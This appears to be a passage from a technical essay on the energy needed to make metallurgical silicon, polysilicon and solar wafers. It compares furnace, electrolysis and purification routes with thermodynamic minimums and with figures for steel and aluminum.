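Condensation saves the silicon, but per molecule of silicon monoxide it releases four times as much heat as the reaction with carbon, which can make the upper zone too hot for either reaction to work well. Condensation also leaves a glassy material that glues the charge into a crust. Gas then breaks through in a few narrow jets and bypasses most of the carbon, so even more silicon monoxide escapes. To prevent this, operators break up the crust and choose types of carbon that react quickly with the gas.

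Silicon monoxide that escapes burns in the air above the charge and becomes silica fume, a fine dust. Filters collect the dust, and plants sell most of it to concrete producers. According to Andresen, in *Aspects of the Metallurgical Silicon Process*, 10 to 20% of the quartz typically ends up as fume. A 35 MW furnace takes in 7.5 tonnes of quartz and 2.8 tonnes of reactive carbon an hour, and produces just over 3 tonnes of silicon and 1 tonne of fume.

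The silicon monoxide lost as fume takes about as much energy to make as silicon. Reducing a mole of quartz with carbon takes 700 kJ to make silicon monoxide and 690 kJ to make silicon, calculated from standard enthalpies. A furnace that loses 15% of its silicon as gas therefore needs about 18% more reaction energy per kilogram of silicon produced.

### Ideal and actual electricity use

Splitting a mole of quartz absorbs 910.7 kJ, and forming two moles of carbon monoxide returns 2 × 110.5 kJ. The furnace has to supply the difference:

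910.7 − 221.0 = 689.7 kJ per mole of silicon

Dividing by 28.09 grams, the mass of one mole of silicon, gives 24.6 MJ/kg, or 6.8 kWh/kg. This figure assumes that the silicon and the gas leave at room temperature. At the temperatures at which they actually leave, the ideal furnace needs about 8.4 kWh/kg, according to Voldsund and colleagues. Slightly more than half of the additional 1.6 kWh heats and melts the silicon.

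Andresen gives about 10.5 kWh/kg for a well-run medium or large furnace. *Emerging Technologies for Decarbonizing Silicon Production* (Hoover, Bell and Rippy, 2024), a review from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives a usual range of 11 to 13 kWh/kg. The table shows approximately where the electricity goes. The yields (the share of the quartz's silicon that leaves as metal) are assumed values within Andresen's range.

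| Where the electricity goes | Well-run furnace, 90% yield (kWh/kg) | Typical furnace, 85% yield (kWh/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction, with cold products | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Heat in the silicon and the gas | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lost silicon monoxide | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Other heat losses and electrical losses | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Total | 10.5 | 12.0 |

Better insulation and a perfect yield would save at most 3.6 kWh/kg in the typical furnace.

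### The energy in the carbon

The 12 kWh of electricity is only 1.4 times the Gibbs floor of 8.5 kWh but, as with aluminum, this ratio leaves out the energy in the carbon. The reaction needs 0.86 kg of carbon per kilogram of silicon, with a heat of combustion of 28.0 MJ, or 7.8 kWh. The typical furnace in the table needs 0.93 kg because it loses silicon monoxide, and it also consumes up to 0.1 kg of its electrodes. The heat of combustion of all this carbon is about 34 MJ. Adding the 43 MJ (12 kWh) of electricity gives 77 MJ/kg, or 2.5 times the floor.

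Even the ideal furnace uses 58 MJ/kg, 1.9 times the minimum. The oxygen leaves as carbon monoxide, which carries away one carbon atom for each oxygen atom and still contains 20 MJ of fuel energy per kilogram of silicon. Most furnaces are open to the air at the top, so the gas burns just above the charge without helping the reaction.

Coal and wood also release tar and gas as they heat up. These volatiles burn above the charge too, and the 77 MJ/kg doesn't include them.

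### What exergy studies found

Exergy analysis measures electricity, carbon and volatiles on one scale. *Energy and exergy analysis of the silicon production process* (Takla, Kamfjord and colleagues, 2013) compares an ideal process, with pure raw materials and no side reactions, to industrial production with and without power generation from waste heat. *Exergy based efficiency indicators for the silicon furnace* (Børset, Kolbeinsen and colleagues, 2015) studies another furnace with two mixtures of carbon materials. *Influence of carbothermic reduction on submerged arc furnace energy efficiency* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2016) reports a range of efficiencies and a case study of heat recovery.

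| Process | Exergy efficiency |
|---|---|
| Takla and colleagues, industrial, no power from waste heat | 33% (± 2) |
| Takla and colleagues, industrial, with power from waste heat | 41% (± 3) |
| Takla and colleagues, ideal | 51% |
| Takla and colleagues, ideal, using the heat in gas at 800 °C | 71% |
| Børset and colleagues, both carbon mixtures | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | 27–35% |

The 51% for the ideal process agrees with the calculation above, in which a perfect furnace used 1.9 times the minimum energy. In every process Takla and colleagues studied, the largest losses came from burning the by-product gases and from the heat in the gas leaving the furnace.

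An efficiency of 30 to 33% corresponds to a headroom of 3.0 to 3.3. This is higher than the 2.5 calculated from electricity, reactive carbon and electrodes, and the volatiles probably explain most of the difference. The case study by Chen and colleagues also suggests that carbon materials supply more energy than their reactive carbon alone. In that study, 2.7 MW of recoverable power was 23% of the furnace's electricity but only 10% of its total energy supply, so electricity was 43% of the total. At 12 kWh of electricity per kilogram, the total would be about 100 MJ/kg. A headroom of about 3 is therefore a better estimate for existing furnaces, and it is close to the values for steel from ore and for aluminum.

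The choice of carbon also affects electricity use. Chen and colleagues found that petroleum coke markedly affected power consumption, which they attribute to how easily it turns into graphite and conducts current. Børset and colleagues got the same overall efficiency from both of their mixtures, but the one without coal used less power. The doctoral thesis *Energy Dissipation and Recovery in the Context of Silicon Production* (2015) compares furnaces on a separate indicator that follows power consumption. Industrial furnaces reached 38 to 41% on this indicator, against an upper limit of 51%.

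*The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* suggests that the best available plants, with a 90% yield and energy recovery, have an exergy efficiency of around 70%. That estimate leaves out heat losses from the furnace and losses in its power supply, so the 41% that Takla and colleagues found for a real process is a better guide to what plants achieve.

### Power from waste heat

Chen and colleagues found that 47 to 55% of the total energy supplied ends up in the hot gas. A boiler can use this heat to make steam for a turbine. The Norwegian silicon producer Elkem opened a plant that does this at its Salten works in November 2021, and it recovers 28% of the electricity that the three furnaces consume, according to Elkem's *Energy recovery*. At that rate, a furnace that uses 12 kWh/kg would recover 3.4 kWh/kg, for a net use of 8.6 kWh/kg.

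More power could be recovered from the hot gas, but not much more. Børset and colleagues calculated that gas at 800 °C contained about 25% of the exergy supplied to the furnace they studied, or roughly 7 kWh per kilogram of silicon. Recovering 3.4 kWh already captures about half of that, and no boiler and turbine can convert all of the exergy into power.

Heat in the liquid silicon is harder to use. A thermoelectric generator turns a temperature difference directly into electricity. In a test described in the doctoral thesis, one placed next to silicon cooling after casting produced at most 160 watts per square meter. The thesis predicts 900 watts per square meter with better cooling and the generator closer to the silicon.

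### Making silicon carbide in a separate reactor

A closed furnace could collect its carbon monoxide as fuel, but silicon monoxide would condense in the gas ducts, and operators need to reach the charge to break up crusts.

Elkem is developing a process that avoids this problem by making silicon carbide in a separate reactor. About two-thirds of the carbon leaves that reactor as concentrated carbon monoxide, which contains about 13 MJ of fuel energy per kilogram of silicon. A furnace then makes silicon from the carbide and more quartz.

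Voldsund and colleagues tested the second step in a pilot furnace 0.8 meters across, running at about 130 kW. They ran five campaigns of four or five days each and raised the carbide's share of the carbon supply from zero to about 60%. Electricity use fell from 34.0 to 11.8 kWh/kg, and the yield, measured from the metal, rose from 48% to 92%. Much of this improvement came from better operation, since during the first campaign the crew had not yet worked out how to feed and stir the furnace.

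The 11.8 kWh also leaves out the energy for making the carbide. Calculated from standard enthalpies, this adds at least 3.5 kWh per kilogram of silicon, for a total above 15 kWh. The pilot furnace lost more than half its heat because it was so small, so a full-size one should be much more efficient. The results show that a furnace can run on a charge with this much carbide, but they don't yet show an energy saving.

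Elkem also wants to use hydrogen to turn the carbon in the gas back into solid carbon. In a conventional furnace, this would take about 0.29 kg of hydrogen per kilogram of silicon, or 14 to 16 kWh of electricity at the electrolyzer efficiencies given earlier. Making the carbide separately takes a third less hydrogen, because carbon monoxide contains less oxygen than carbon dioxide. Even so, recycling all the carbon would nearly double the electricity needed to make silicon.

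### Hydrogen and metals as reductants

Hydrogen can reduce iron ore to iron, but it is not a workable way to reduce quartz directly to silicon. According to Hoover and colleagues, hydrogen at normal pressure could reduce quartz only at temperatures above 2,400 °C, while *The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* finds that the reaction remains unfavorable up to 3,000 °C. The reaction is so unfavorable because each molecule of hydrogen gas becomes one molecule of water vapor, so entropy rises much less than when solid carbon becomes gas.

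Hydrogen can turn quartz into silicon monoxide, which could then react with methane to form silicon carbide. The monoxide could also condense into silicon and quartz, but experimenters have found the silicon hard to separate. These routes are still at the laboratory stage, and Hoover and colleagues don't report how much energy they use.

Aluminum and magnesium do reduce quartz, because they bind oxygen more tightly than silicon does. The European project SisAl melts quartz with lime and adds aluminum. Laboratory tests have produced silicon this way at 1,650 °C. In other experiments, magnesium reduced about 75% of the silicon in quartz in four hours at 900 °C, and all of it in 20 minutes at 1,000 °C.

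Making the aluminum takes a lot of energy, however. Each kilogram of silicon requires 1.28 kg of aluminum, which takes about 18 kWh of electricity to smelt at the world average. Even if the smelter reuses the alumina that the reaction produces, electricity and anodes account for 87 MJ per kilogram of silicon, not counting the energy to melt the quartz and lime. The process makes more sense with dross, a mixture of aluminum and alumina that smelters skim off molten metal and would otherwise have to reprocess.

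### Electrolysis of quartz

Each silicon atom takes four electrons, so an electrolysis cell at full current efficiency uses 3.8 kWh per kilogram of silicon for each volt across it. *Electrowinning of Silicon using SiO2* (Jahrsengene and Osen, 2026) calculates a minimum of 5.63 kWh/kg at 1,000 °C with a carbon anode and 9.55 kWh/kg with an inert anode. Both figures include the energy to heat the quartz but exclude losses. The carbon anode supplies the difference, as it does in aluminum smelting.

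For a practical cell, they assume 3 V and a current efficiency of 80%, which gives about 14 kWh/kg. They conclude that electrolysis will probably use more energy than today's furnaces. That is true of electricity, but the furnaces also consume carbon. With an inert anode, the cell's total energy use would be 14 kWh/kg, or 50 MJ/kg. This is 1.7 times the Gibbs floor, compared with about 3 times for existing furnaces. The 50 MJ/kg excludes the energy for making anodes and cleaning salt off the silicon.

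Lower published figures call for caution. Hoover and colleagues cite 13 kWh/kg for cells with graphite anodes, and claims of 7 to 9 kWh/kg for a cell with a titanium oxide anode. The claimed range is below the 9.55 kWh/kg minimum for a cell that supplies its own heat. Laboratory cells often get heat from outside, and Jahrsengene and Osen warn that some anodes react at a lower voltage than is required to form oxygen.

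Zolan, Hoover and Rippy (2026), in *Techno-Economic Comparison of Molten-Salt Electrolysis and Carbothermic Reduction*, assume that electrolysis uses 9 kWh per kg of silicon and a furnace uses 12, but a cell with their voltage of 2.5 V and current efficiency of 90% would use 10.6 kWh/kg. They estimate that an electrolysis plant making 75,000 tonnes a year could produce silicon for 8% less than a new furnace plant. This comparison is weak evidence for either process because their electricity costs appear to contain an error. At their price of 4.2 cents per kWh, a 120 MW furnace plant running all year would use about $44 million of electricity, but they count only $1.9 million, plus a charge for peak demand.

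The main obstacle is that electrolysis below silicon's melting point of 1,414 °C is slow. The silicon forms as a solid on the electrode, conducts poorly and comes out coated in salt. Quartz also dissolves slowly, taking hours in some of the salts tested. An electrolysis plant would need a much larger area than today's furnaces for the same output. According to Jahrsengene and Osen, a 38-square-meter silicon furnace makes 40 to 60 tonnes a day, while a 48-square-meter aluminum cell makes about 2.2 tonnes of aluminum.

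Cells that produce liquid silicon could run faster, but they need molten oxides, which conduct poorly. An experiment in 1981 needed 16 V and had a current efficiency of only 15 to 22%, so it used more than 300 kWh/kg. Liquid silicon also floats on the melt, whereas iron and aluminum sink, so designers can't just copy existing cells. One proposal is to dissolve the silicon in a heavier metal such as copper and recover it in a second compartment.

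## Purifying silicon for solar cells and chips

Silicon from an arc furnace is only 98 to 99% pure. Solar cells need six or seven nines (99.9999% or 99.99999%), and computer chips need eleven or twelve (Yasuda and Nohira 2022, *Electrochemical production of silicon*). Purifying silicon to solar grade takes more than twice as much energy as making it from quartz, although the thermodynamic minimum for purification is close to zero.

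### The minimum work of separation

Mixing two substances raises their entropy, and separating them takes at least enough work to reverse that. For an ideal mixture, in which the atoms have no preference for their own kind, the minimum work per mole of mixture is

W = −RT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where R is the gas constant, 8.314 J per mole per kelvin, and x is the fraction of impurity atoms. With 1% impurity at 25 °C, W is 139 J per mole. Dividing by the mass of silicon in a mole of the mixture gives 0.005 MJ/kg, or 0.0014 kWh/kg.

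Real impurities form bonds with silicon, but there are too few of them to change the result much. Even a bond energy of 100 kJ per mole of impurity would add only 0.04 MJ/kg.

Extreme purity hardly raises the minimum energy either. Impurity atoms take more work to remove as they become rarer, about 34 kJ per mole at one part per million compared with 11 kJ at 1%, but their number falls much faster than the work per atom rises. Removing the last part per million takes at least 1.3 J per kilogram of silicon, which is the work needed to lift that kilogram 13 cm.

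Chinese plants used an average of 54.5 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon in 2024, about 39,000 times the minimum. The ratio is so large because these plants turn all of the silicon into a gas, purify the gas and turn it back into a solid, instead of removing only the impurities.

### The Siemens process

Most plants use the Siemens process, which makes polysilicon, a very pure solid composed of many small crystals. It has four main steps:

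1. At about 300 °C, powdered silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride to form trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C: Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂. About a tenth of the silicon becomes silicon tetrachloride (SiCl₄) instead.
2. Distillation columns separate the trichlorosilane from substances with other boiling points. Silicon tetrachloride, for example, boils at 57 °C.
3. Trichlorosilane vapor and hydrogen flow past silicon rods at about 1,100 °C, and silicon forms on the rods: SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3 HCl.
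4. The plant cools the exhaust gas to separate its components. Hydrogen goes back to the rods and hydrogen chloride to the first step. Silicon tetrachloride can react with hydrogen and fresh silicon to make more trichlorosilane.

Making trichlorosilane and depositing silicon from it are opposite reactions, so the cycle needs almost no net energy, much like dissolving and precipitating aluminum hydroxide in a refinery. Deposition absorbs about 2 kWh per kilogram of silicon, calculated from standard enthalpies. In practice, deposition absorbs less because some of the trichlorosilane turns into silicon tetrachloride in a reaction that takes almost no heat.

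### Why hot rods and cold walls waste electricity

A current through the rods heats them, and they grow from 1 or 2 cm thick to between 13 and 20 cm. The steel walls around them need constant cooling. *Deposition reactors for solar grade silicon* (Ramos, Filtvedt and colleagues, 2015) explains that industrial reactors have to keep their walls below 400 to 500 °C, because otherwise silicon would also form as particles in the gas, which lowers the quality of the product.

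The rods therefore radiate heat to walls that return very little of it. A black surface emits about 200 kW per square meter at 1,100 °C but only 12 kW at 400 °C. If a rod's diameter grows by 1.9 mm an hour, each square meter of its surface gains 2.2 kg of silicon an hour. A lone black rod would therefore lose about 86 kWh per kilogram of silicon deposited. Industrial reactors use about half as much because silicon isn't perfectly black and dozens of rods stand together and heat each other.

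Radiation carries away about half of the energy used in industrial reactors, according to the thesis *Lowering the energy consumption of the chemical vapor deposition polysilicon production process*. Much of the rest leaves with the hot gas.

Cooler rods would radiate less but grow more slowly, and Ramos and colleagues put the best compromise at 1,100 to 1,150 °C. Shinier walls are a better way to save energy, since they reflect heat back to the rods. In a simulation of a small laboratory reactor, Ramos and colleagues lowered the walls' emissivity (how readily they absorb and emit radiation) from 0.85 to 0.3, and the rods became 87 °C hotter at the same power. The thesis suggests adding heat shields and replacing the thin starting rods with hollow cylinders, which have more surface for silicon to grow on.

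Plants recover 70 to 85% of the energy supplied to the deposition reactors as heat, which they use mostly to run the distillation columns. The temperature of this heat is too low to deposit more silicon.

### Solar grade and electronic grade

The most detailed recent breakdown is in *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. The table shows the study's estimates for the Siemens process, using the low end of its range for solar grade.

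| Step | Solar grade (kWh/kg) | Electronic grade (kWh/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Making trichlorosilane | 9 | 9 |
| Distillation, using waste heat | 0 | 0 |
| Depositing silicon on the rods | 35 | 66 |
| Gas recovery, hydrogen and other equipment | 16 | 16 |
| Etching the surface | – | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 92 |

Almost all of the difference comes from how fast the silicon is deposited. Electronic-grade rods have to grow evenly, so plants use less trichlorosilane in the gas. The rods then grow by 1 mm an hour instead of 1.9 mm, so they radiate heat for almost twice as long per kilogram. Electronic-grade silicon also needs five rounds of distillation instead of three, but waste heat supplies the energy for the extra rounds.

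Brailovsky and colleagues checked the 92 kWh/kg figure in two other ways. Company accounts gave 102 to 124 kWh/kg, assuming 90% of each company's electricity went into polysilicon. Extrapolating from a 2002 figure for the German producer Wacker gave 110 kWh/kg, assuming electricity use per kilogram fell by the same amount each year for electronic grade as for solar grade. Their overall estimate is 92 to 124 kWh/kg, with up to 200 for the purest products. Wacker, which makes electronic-grade silicon, commissioned the study. The production figures behind the company estimates are also uncertain.

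### How fast electricity use has fallen

According to the same study, Chinese plants used 71 kWh of electricity per kg of solar-grade silicon in 2018, 63 in 2021 and 54.5 in 2024, an average drop of 2.75 kWh/kg a year. The forecast for 2030 is 49 kWh/kg, which implies that electricity use will fall only a third as fast.

Brailovsky and colleagues call this yearly fall a learning rate. The term usually means the saving from each doubling of cumulative production, but they fitted a straight line to calendar years. Their line would reach zero around 2055, so it can't describe the long run. It also doesn't show how much a fast-growing industry would save by building more plants.

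They attribute part of the fall to the spread of granular silicon, which takes less electricity to make. The 2024 figure comes from *中国光伏产业发展路线图（2024-2025 年）*, the China Photovoltaic Industry Association's roadmap, by 刘, 江 and colleagues. According to the roadmap, that figure covers only rod silicon, so granular silicon can't explain it. The roadmap credits larger reactors and thicker starting rods with a 3.5% fall in deposition electricity in 2024, to 41.5 kWh/kg. Deposition accounts for three-quarters of the total, a larger share than in the German breakdown.

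### Granular silicon

The main alternative deposits silicon on small grains instead of rods. Plants first convert trichlorosilane to silane (SiH₄), which breaks down at a much lower temperature:

SiH₄ → Si + 2 H₂

In a fluidized-bed reactor, rising gas keeps silicon grains in motion at 600 to 800 °C. Silane decomposes on the grains, which grow until they are large enough to remove. A surface at 700 °C radiates a quarter as much heat as one at 1,100 °C. Most grains also lose less heat because they face other hot grains instead of a cold wall, and the reaction releases a little heat.

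Trichlorosilane would be simpler to use in such a reactor, but it needs 900 to 1,100 °C and can leave chlorine in the silicon. Removing the chlorine takes more heat and hydrogen, which cancels much of the saving.

The Chinese producer GCL reported using 13.8 kWh of electricity per kilogram of granular silicon in December 2024, according to OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*. That is a quarter of the average for silicon rods, but the figure doesn't include steam. 刘 and colleagues report that granular plants buy about three times as much steam as rod plants, or roughly 23 kg per kilogram of silicon. At about 2.8 MJ per kilogram of steam, that adds 65 MJ to the 50 MJ of electricity. Granular plants probably need so much steam because they have no hot rods to supply waste heat for distillation.

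The sum, 115 MJ/kg, is within the range of 108 to 123 MJ/kg that Fang (2026), of the market research firm InfoLink, gives for existing granular plants. Rod silicon averaged 199 MJ/kg in 2025, so granular silicon takes about 40% less delivered energy. The saving in exergy is larger, because more than half of the energy for granular silicon is steam.

Lower purity has limited the use of granular silicon. Ramos and colleagues describe it as less pure than rod silicon, with problems of dust and porosity, so it is used in solar cells but rarely in chips. ITRPV (2026), an international roadmap for the solar industry, puts granular silicon's share of the polysilicon market at about 15% in 2025 and projects around 28% within ten years.

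### China's limits for 2027

China has set mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants from January 1, 2027. They are in kilograms of coal equivalent, each worth 29.3 MJ, and count electricity at 3.6 MJ per kilowatt-hour. The figures are therefore delivered energy and need only a change of units:

| | Rod silicon (MJ/kg) | Granular silicon (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Current plants | 199 (average, 2025) | 108–123 |
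| Limit for existing plants | 185 | 135 |
| Limit for new plants | 161 | 117 |
| Strictest grade | 147 | 106 |

pv magazine's *China adopts tougher mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants* (2026) cites an industry estimate that only 45% of rod capacity could meet the limit for existing plants. Fang's estimate is 60%, but it excludes idle plants, many of which are old and inefficient. Leading producers are well ahead of the average. Tongwei's plants, for example, used 46 kWh of electricity per kilogram in 2024.

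The new standard also tightens the rules on hydrogen and starting rods that plants buy. Under the old rules, a plant could report lower energy use by buying these instead of making them.

### Purifying silicon without turning it into a gas

Upgraded metallurgical silicon is made without trichlorosilane. *Production of Upgraded Metallurgical Grade (UMG) silicon* (Míguez Novoa, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish process in which molten slag takes up boron and a vacuum draws off phosphorus. The silicon then freezes slowly from one side, and metals stay in the remaining liquid. Boron and phosphorus need their own steps because they enter the solid much more readily than metals do.

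The product is about 99.9999% pure, with less than 0.2 parts per million of boron, 0.1 to 0.3 of phosphorus and less than 0.5 of metals. Melting silicon from room temperature takes at least 0.84 kWh/kg, so three separate melts would take at least 2.5 kWh/kg. Real furnaces lose heat and would use several times that, but probably far less than the Siemens process.

On a production line for an older type of solar cell, cells made from this silicon averaged 18.40% efficiency, compared with 18.49% for cells made from ordinary polysilicon. A more advanced design reached 20.1% after an extra treatment to draw metals out of the wafers. But the most common cell type, which uses single crystals, now averages 25.4% in China. Cells at 20.1% would need a quarter more area, and therefore more glass and framing, to produce the same power. Míguez Novoa and colleagues report that poor market conditions stopped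 plans for a commercial plant, and ITRPV finds no significant market share for direct purification.

Electrorefining, another option, dissolves impure silicon at one electrode and deposits purer silicon at the other. The starting material and product are almost the same, so the minimum voltage is close to zero, but one proposal reviewed by Yasuda and Nohira used 4.5 V, equivalent to 17 kWh/kg at full current efficiency. Purity is the difficulty here too. Boron and titanium are hard to remove, and a continuous process tested in the 1980s reached only 99.99% purity.

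### Growing and slicing crystals

Most solar cells and nearly all chips need a single crystal. In the Czochralski process, a furnace melts polysilicon in a crucible, then a machine dips a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls it up. Silicon freezes onto the seed in the same crystal pattern and forms a long cylinder. For solar cells, saws then trim the cylinder into a bar with a nearly square cross section.

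Melting polysilicon and growing it into a crystal bar took 22.3 kWh per kilogram of finished bar in 2024, according to Liu (刘) and colleagues, compared with the 0.84 kWh/kg needed for melting. The furnace has to stay hot while the crystal grows, and it loses heat the whole time. Each kilogram of bar takes 1.06 kg of polysilicon.

Diamond-coated wires then slice the bar into wafers. A kilogram of bar yields about 69 wafers that are 182 mm wide and 130 µm thick. Each weighs about 10 grams, so about 0.69 kg of each kilogram becomes wafers. The bar loses about 58 µm of its length for each wafer, including breakage and rejects, although the wire core is only 33 to 35 µm thick.

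Slicing uses 79,000 kWh per million wafers, or 28 MJ per kilogram of wafer. The silicon lost in slicing wastes much more energy than the slicing itself uses, because that silicon has already been through every earlier step.

### The energy in a kilogram of wafer

The table adds up the delivered energy that average Chinese plants used in 2024 to turn quartz into solar wafers. The figure for metallurgical silicon is the previous section's estimate, three times the Gibbs floor. Polysilicon plants use 1.07 kg of metallurgical silicon per kilogram of polysilicon.

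| Step | MJ per kg of that step's product | kg needed per kg of wafer | MJ per kg of wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallurgical silicon | 92 | 1.64 | 151 |
| Polysilicon from rods | 217 | 1.54 | 333 |
| Crystal bar | 80 | 1.45 | 116 |
| Slicing | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | 629 |

This is 21 times the Gibbs floor of 30.5 MJ/kg, whereas steel and aluminum take about 3 times their floors. A kilogram of unsliced solar-grade crystal takes 415 MJ. A kilogram of crystal for chips would take 560 to 680 MJ if growing it used the same energy and wasted the same share of polysilicon. The true figure is probably higher, because chipmakers accept less of each crystal.

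Polysilicon production has improved faster than the other steps after the furnace. Its total energy use fell by 8.6% in 2024 and another 8% in 2025, while energy use for crystal growth fell by 4.7% in 2024. Use of purchased steam, which is a small part of the total for rod plants, fell by 15.4% in 2024. In early 2025 the Chinese association expected energy use for rod silicon to fall to 190 MJ/kg by 2030, but according to OPIS, it now expects that level in 2026.

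The amount of silicon in each watt of solar capacity has fallen even faster. It fell from 8 grams in 2000 to 3.2 grams in 2020, according to Yasuda and Nohira. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Expects TOPCon To Lead As BC And Tandem Technologies Expand* gives about 1.7 grams for a common wafer size in 2026 and a forecast of 1.3 grams in 2036. Part of the drop comes from more efficient cells, and much of the rest comes from thinner wafers and narrower cuts.

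Cheap polysilicon weakens the incentive to use less of it. In 2024, wafers for the most common cell type became 5 µm thicker as polysilicon prices fell. Methods that make wafers without sawing would avoid the cutting loss, but PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* forecasts that they will enter the market only around 2033 and stay below a 1% share through 2036.

Larger savings are possible with equipment that already exists. Replacing rods with granular silicon would lower the total from 629 to about 475 MJ per kilogram of wafer. China's new standards also cover crystal growth and slicing. If every step after the arc furnace met their strictest grade, with granular silicon and the same material waste as now, the total would be about 410 MJ/kg, or 13 times the Gibbs floor. Making metallurgical silicon would then account for more than a third of the energy.

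## Why plants stay above the minimum

The table puts the three elements on the common convention, counting every step from ore to product.

| Product | Gibbs floor (MJ/kg) | Best practice (MJ/kg) | Typical practice (MJ/kg) | Headroom, best | Headroom, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid steel, blast furnace route | 6.6 | 18 | 20.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Aluminum | 29.3 | 76 | 86 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Silicon, metallurgical grade | 30.5 | 74 | 92 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
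| Silicon, solar wafers | 30.5 | 410 | 629 | 13 | 21 |

The best-practice figures are estimates that combine the best result for each step. For steel, they use the most efficient equipment in the survey by Jamison and colleagues. For aluminum, they combine Hydro's Karmøy cells with the best refinery and anode plant in the survey by Das and colleagues. The silicon furnace generates power from its waste heat. The wafer figure assumes granular silicon and China's strictest energy grade at every later step.

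For steel, aluminum and metallurgical silicon, bringing every plant up to best practice would cut energy use by only 10 to 20%, so old or badly run plants explain little of the gap.

### Speed costs energy

At exactly its minimum energy, a reaction runs backward as fast as it runs forward and yields nothing. To get a product, a plant has to apply extra voltage, extra heat or an excess of reacting gas. Faster production requires more of these, and the extra energy ends up as heat.

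An electrolysis cell shows the trade-off most simply. Treated as a plain resistor, its voltage is

V = V₀ + r × j

where V₀ is the minimum voltage, j is the current through each square centimeter, and r is the resistance of one square centimeter of cell. The energy lost per kilogram is proportional to r × j. The cell area needed for a given daily output is proportional to 1 ÷ j. Halving the loss therefore takes twice the area, unless engineers can lower r.

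The next table applies this to the 4.2 V aluminum cell described earlier, which has a minimum of 1.2 V at its working temperature. At 0.8 amperes per square centimeter, r is 3.75 ohm-square centimeters. For simplicity, the table assumes 100% current efficiency.

| Current density (A/cm²) | Voltage | Energy above the 1.2 V minimum (kWh/kg) | Cell area for 1 kg a day (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 7.2 | 17.9 | 78 |
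| 0.8 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 155 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 310 |
| 0.2 | 1.95 | 2.2 | 621 |

The model is crude, because the overvoltage at the electrodes doesn't rise linearly with current. But it predicts 3.4 V for a cell whose current falls by a quarter, close to the 3.38 V from a detailed design of such a cell. A real smelter couldn't achieve the last row, because an aluminum cell freezes below about 2.1 V even with perfect insulation.

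In the same model, prices determine efficiency. Per kilogram of metal, the cost of lost electricity is proportional to the current density j and the cost of cell area is inversely proportional to it, so the total is lowest where the two costs are equal. The best current density is therefore proportional to the square root of the cell's cost divided by the price of electricity. If cells cost a quarter as much, a smelter would run them at half the current density and lose half as much energy per kilogram. A fourfold drop in the price of electricity would instead lead the smelter to double both.

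### Hot vessels leak heat

A furnace loses heat through its surface, but its output usually depends on its volume. Doubling every dimension multiplies the volume by eight but the surface by only four, so the heat lost per kilogram of product falls by half. The pilot silicon furnace described earlier, 0.8 meters across, lost more than half its heat. In a well-run industrial furnace, heat leaks and electrical losses together take about 11% of the electricity.

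Electrolysis cells gain less from size because their output depends on the area of the electrodes. Widening a cell increases the area of its top and bottom in proportion to its output, so only the share of heat lost through its sides shrinks. Das and colleagues observe that high efficiency is often easier to reach in large aluminum plants, but some of a large plant's savings come from pumps, boilers and other shared equipment.

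Heat leaks also limit how much a plant can save by slowing down. A hot vessel loses about the same heat each hour whatever its output, so at half the output it loses about twice as much per kilogram. Below some rate, the extra heat loss outweighs the energy saved by driving the reaction less hard. Cells that work near room temperature don't have this limit and could, in principle, run very slowly.

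### Where a steelworks loses its exergy

An exergy analysis shows losses that a heat balance misses. *Future Technologies for Energy-Efficient Iron and Steel Making* (de Beer, Worrell and Blok, 1998) has the most complete one for steel. The analysis covers a model steelworks that industry experts had assembled from the most efficient equipment of the early 1980s.

For each tonne of hot-rolled steel, 22.6 GJ of exergy enters the plant, mostly as coal. The steel keeps 6.6 GJ, about the same as the Gibbs floor, and by-products such as tar and gas take 4.3 GJ. The plant loses the rest:

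| Cause of loss | Exergy lost (GJ per tonne of rolled steel) |
|---|---|
| Heat escaping from hot materials and equipment | 3.6 |
| Burning fuel | 2.0–2.5 |
| Other reactions, mixing and gas friction | 1.5–2.0 |
| Heat and unused fuel in waste gases | 1.6 |
| Heat passing from hotter to cooler materials | 1.0–1.5 |
| Compressors, turbines and other causes | 0.5–1.0 |
| Lost coal, ore and iron | 0.3 |
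| Total | 11.6 |

More than half of the loss occurs inside the equipment, where better insulation can't reduce it. Burning fuel is the largest source of this internal loss. When a fuel burns in air that hasn't been preheated, about 30% of its exergy is lost even if no heat escapes, because the flame's heat can do less work than the fuel could have. Preheating the air reduces this loss, and a process that doesn't burn fuel avoids it.

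Repeated heating and cooling causes much of the remainder. In the model plant, coke and sinter cool completely before they enter the blast furnace, and three-quarters of the cast steel cools before the rolling mill reheats it. Casting alone loses 1.1 GJ of exergy per tonne.

### Recovering heat takes equipment and time

De Beer and colleagues count 5.5 GJ of heat per tonne in the plant's hot gases, slag, coke and steel, with an exergy of 3.1 GJ. The best source is freshly cast steel, whose 1.39 GJ of heat contains 1.06 GJ of exergy. Air from the sinter cooler contains 0.97 GJ of heat but, at 350 °C, only 0.28 GJ of exergy.

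Capturing the heat at a high temperature makes it more useful but slows the cooling. Steel at 1,800 K (about 1,530 °C) radiates heat to any cooler surface, and that surface radiates some of it back. A heat exchanger at 1,000 K returns 10% of the radiation, while one at 1,600 K returns over 60%. The hotter exchanger delivers heat with about 16% more exergy per joule, but it absorbs heat less than half as fast, so a plant would need more than twice the exchanger surface to cool steel at the rate the same caster produces it.

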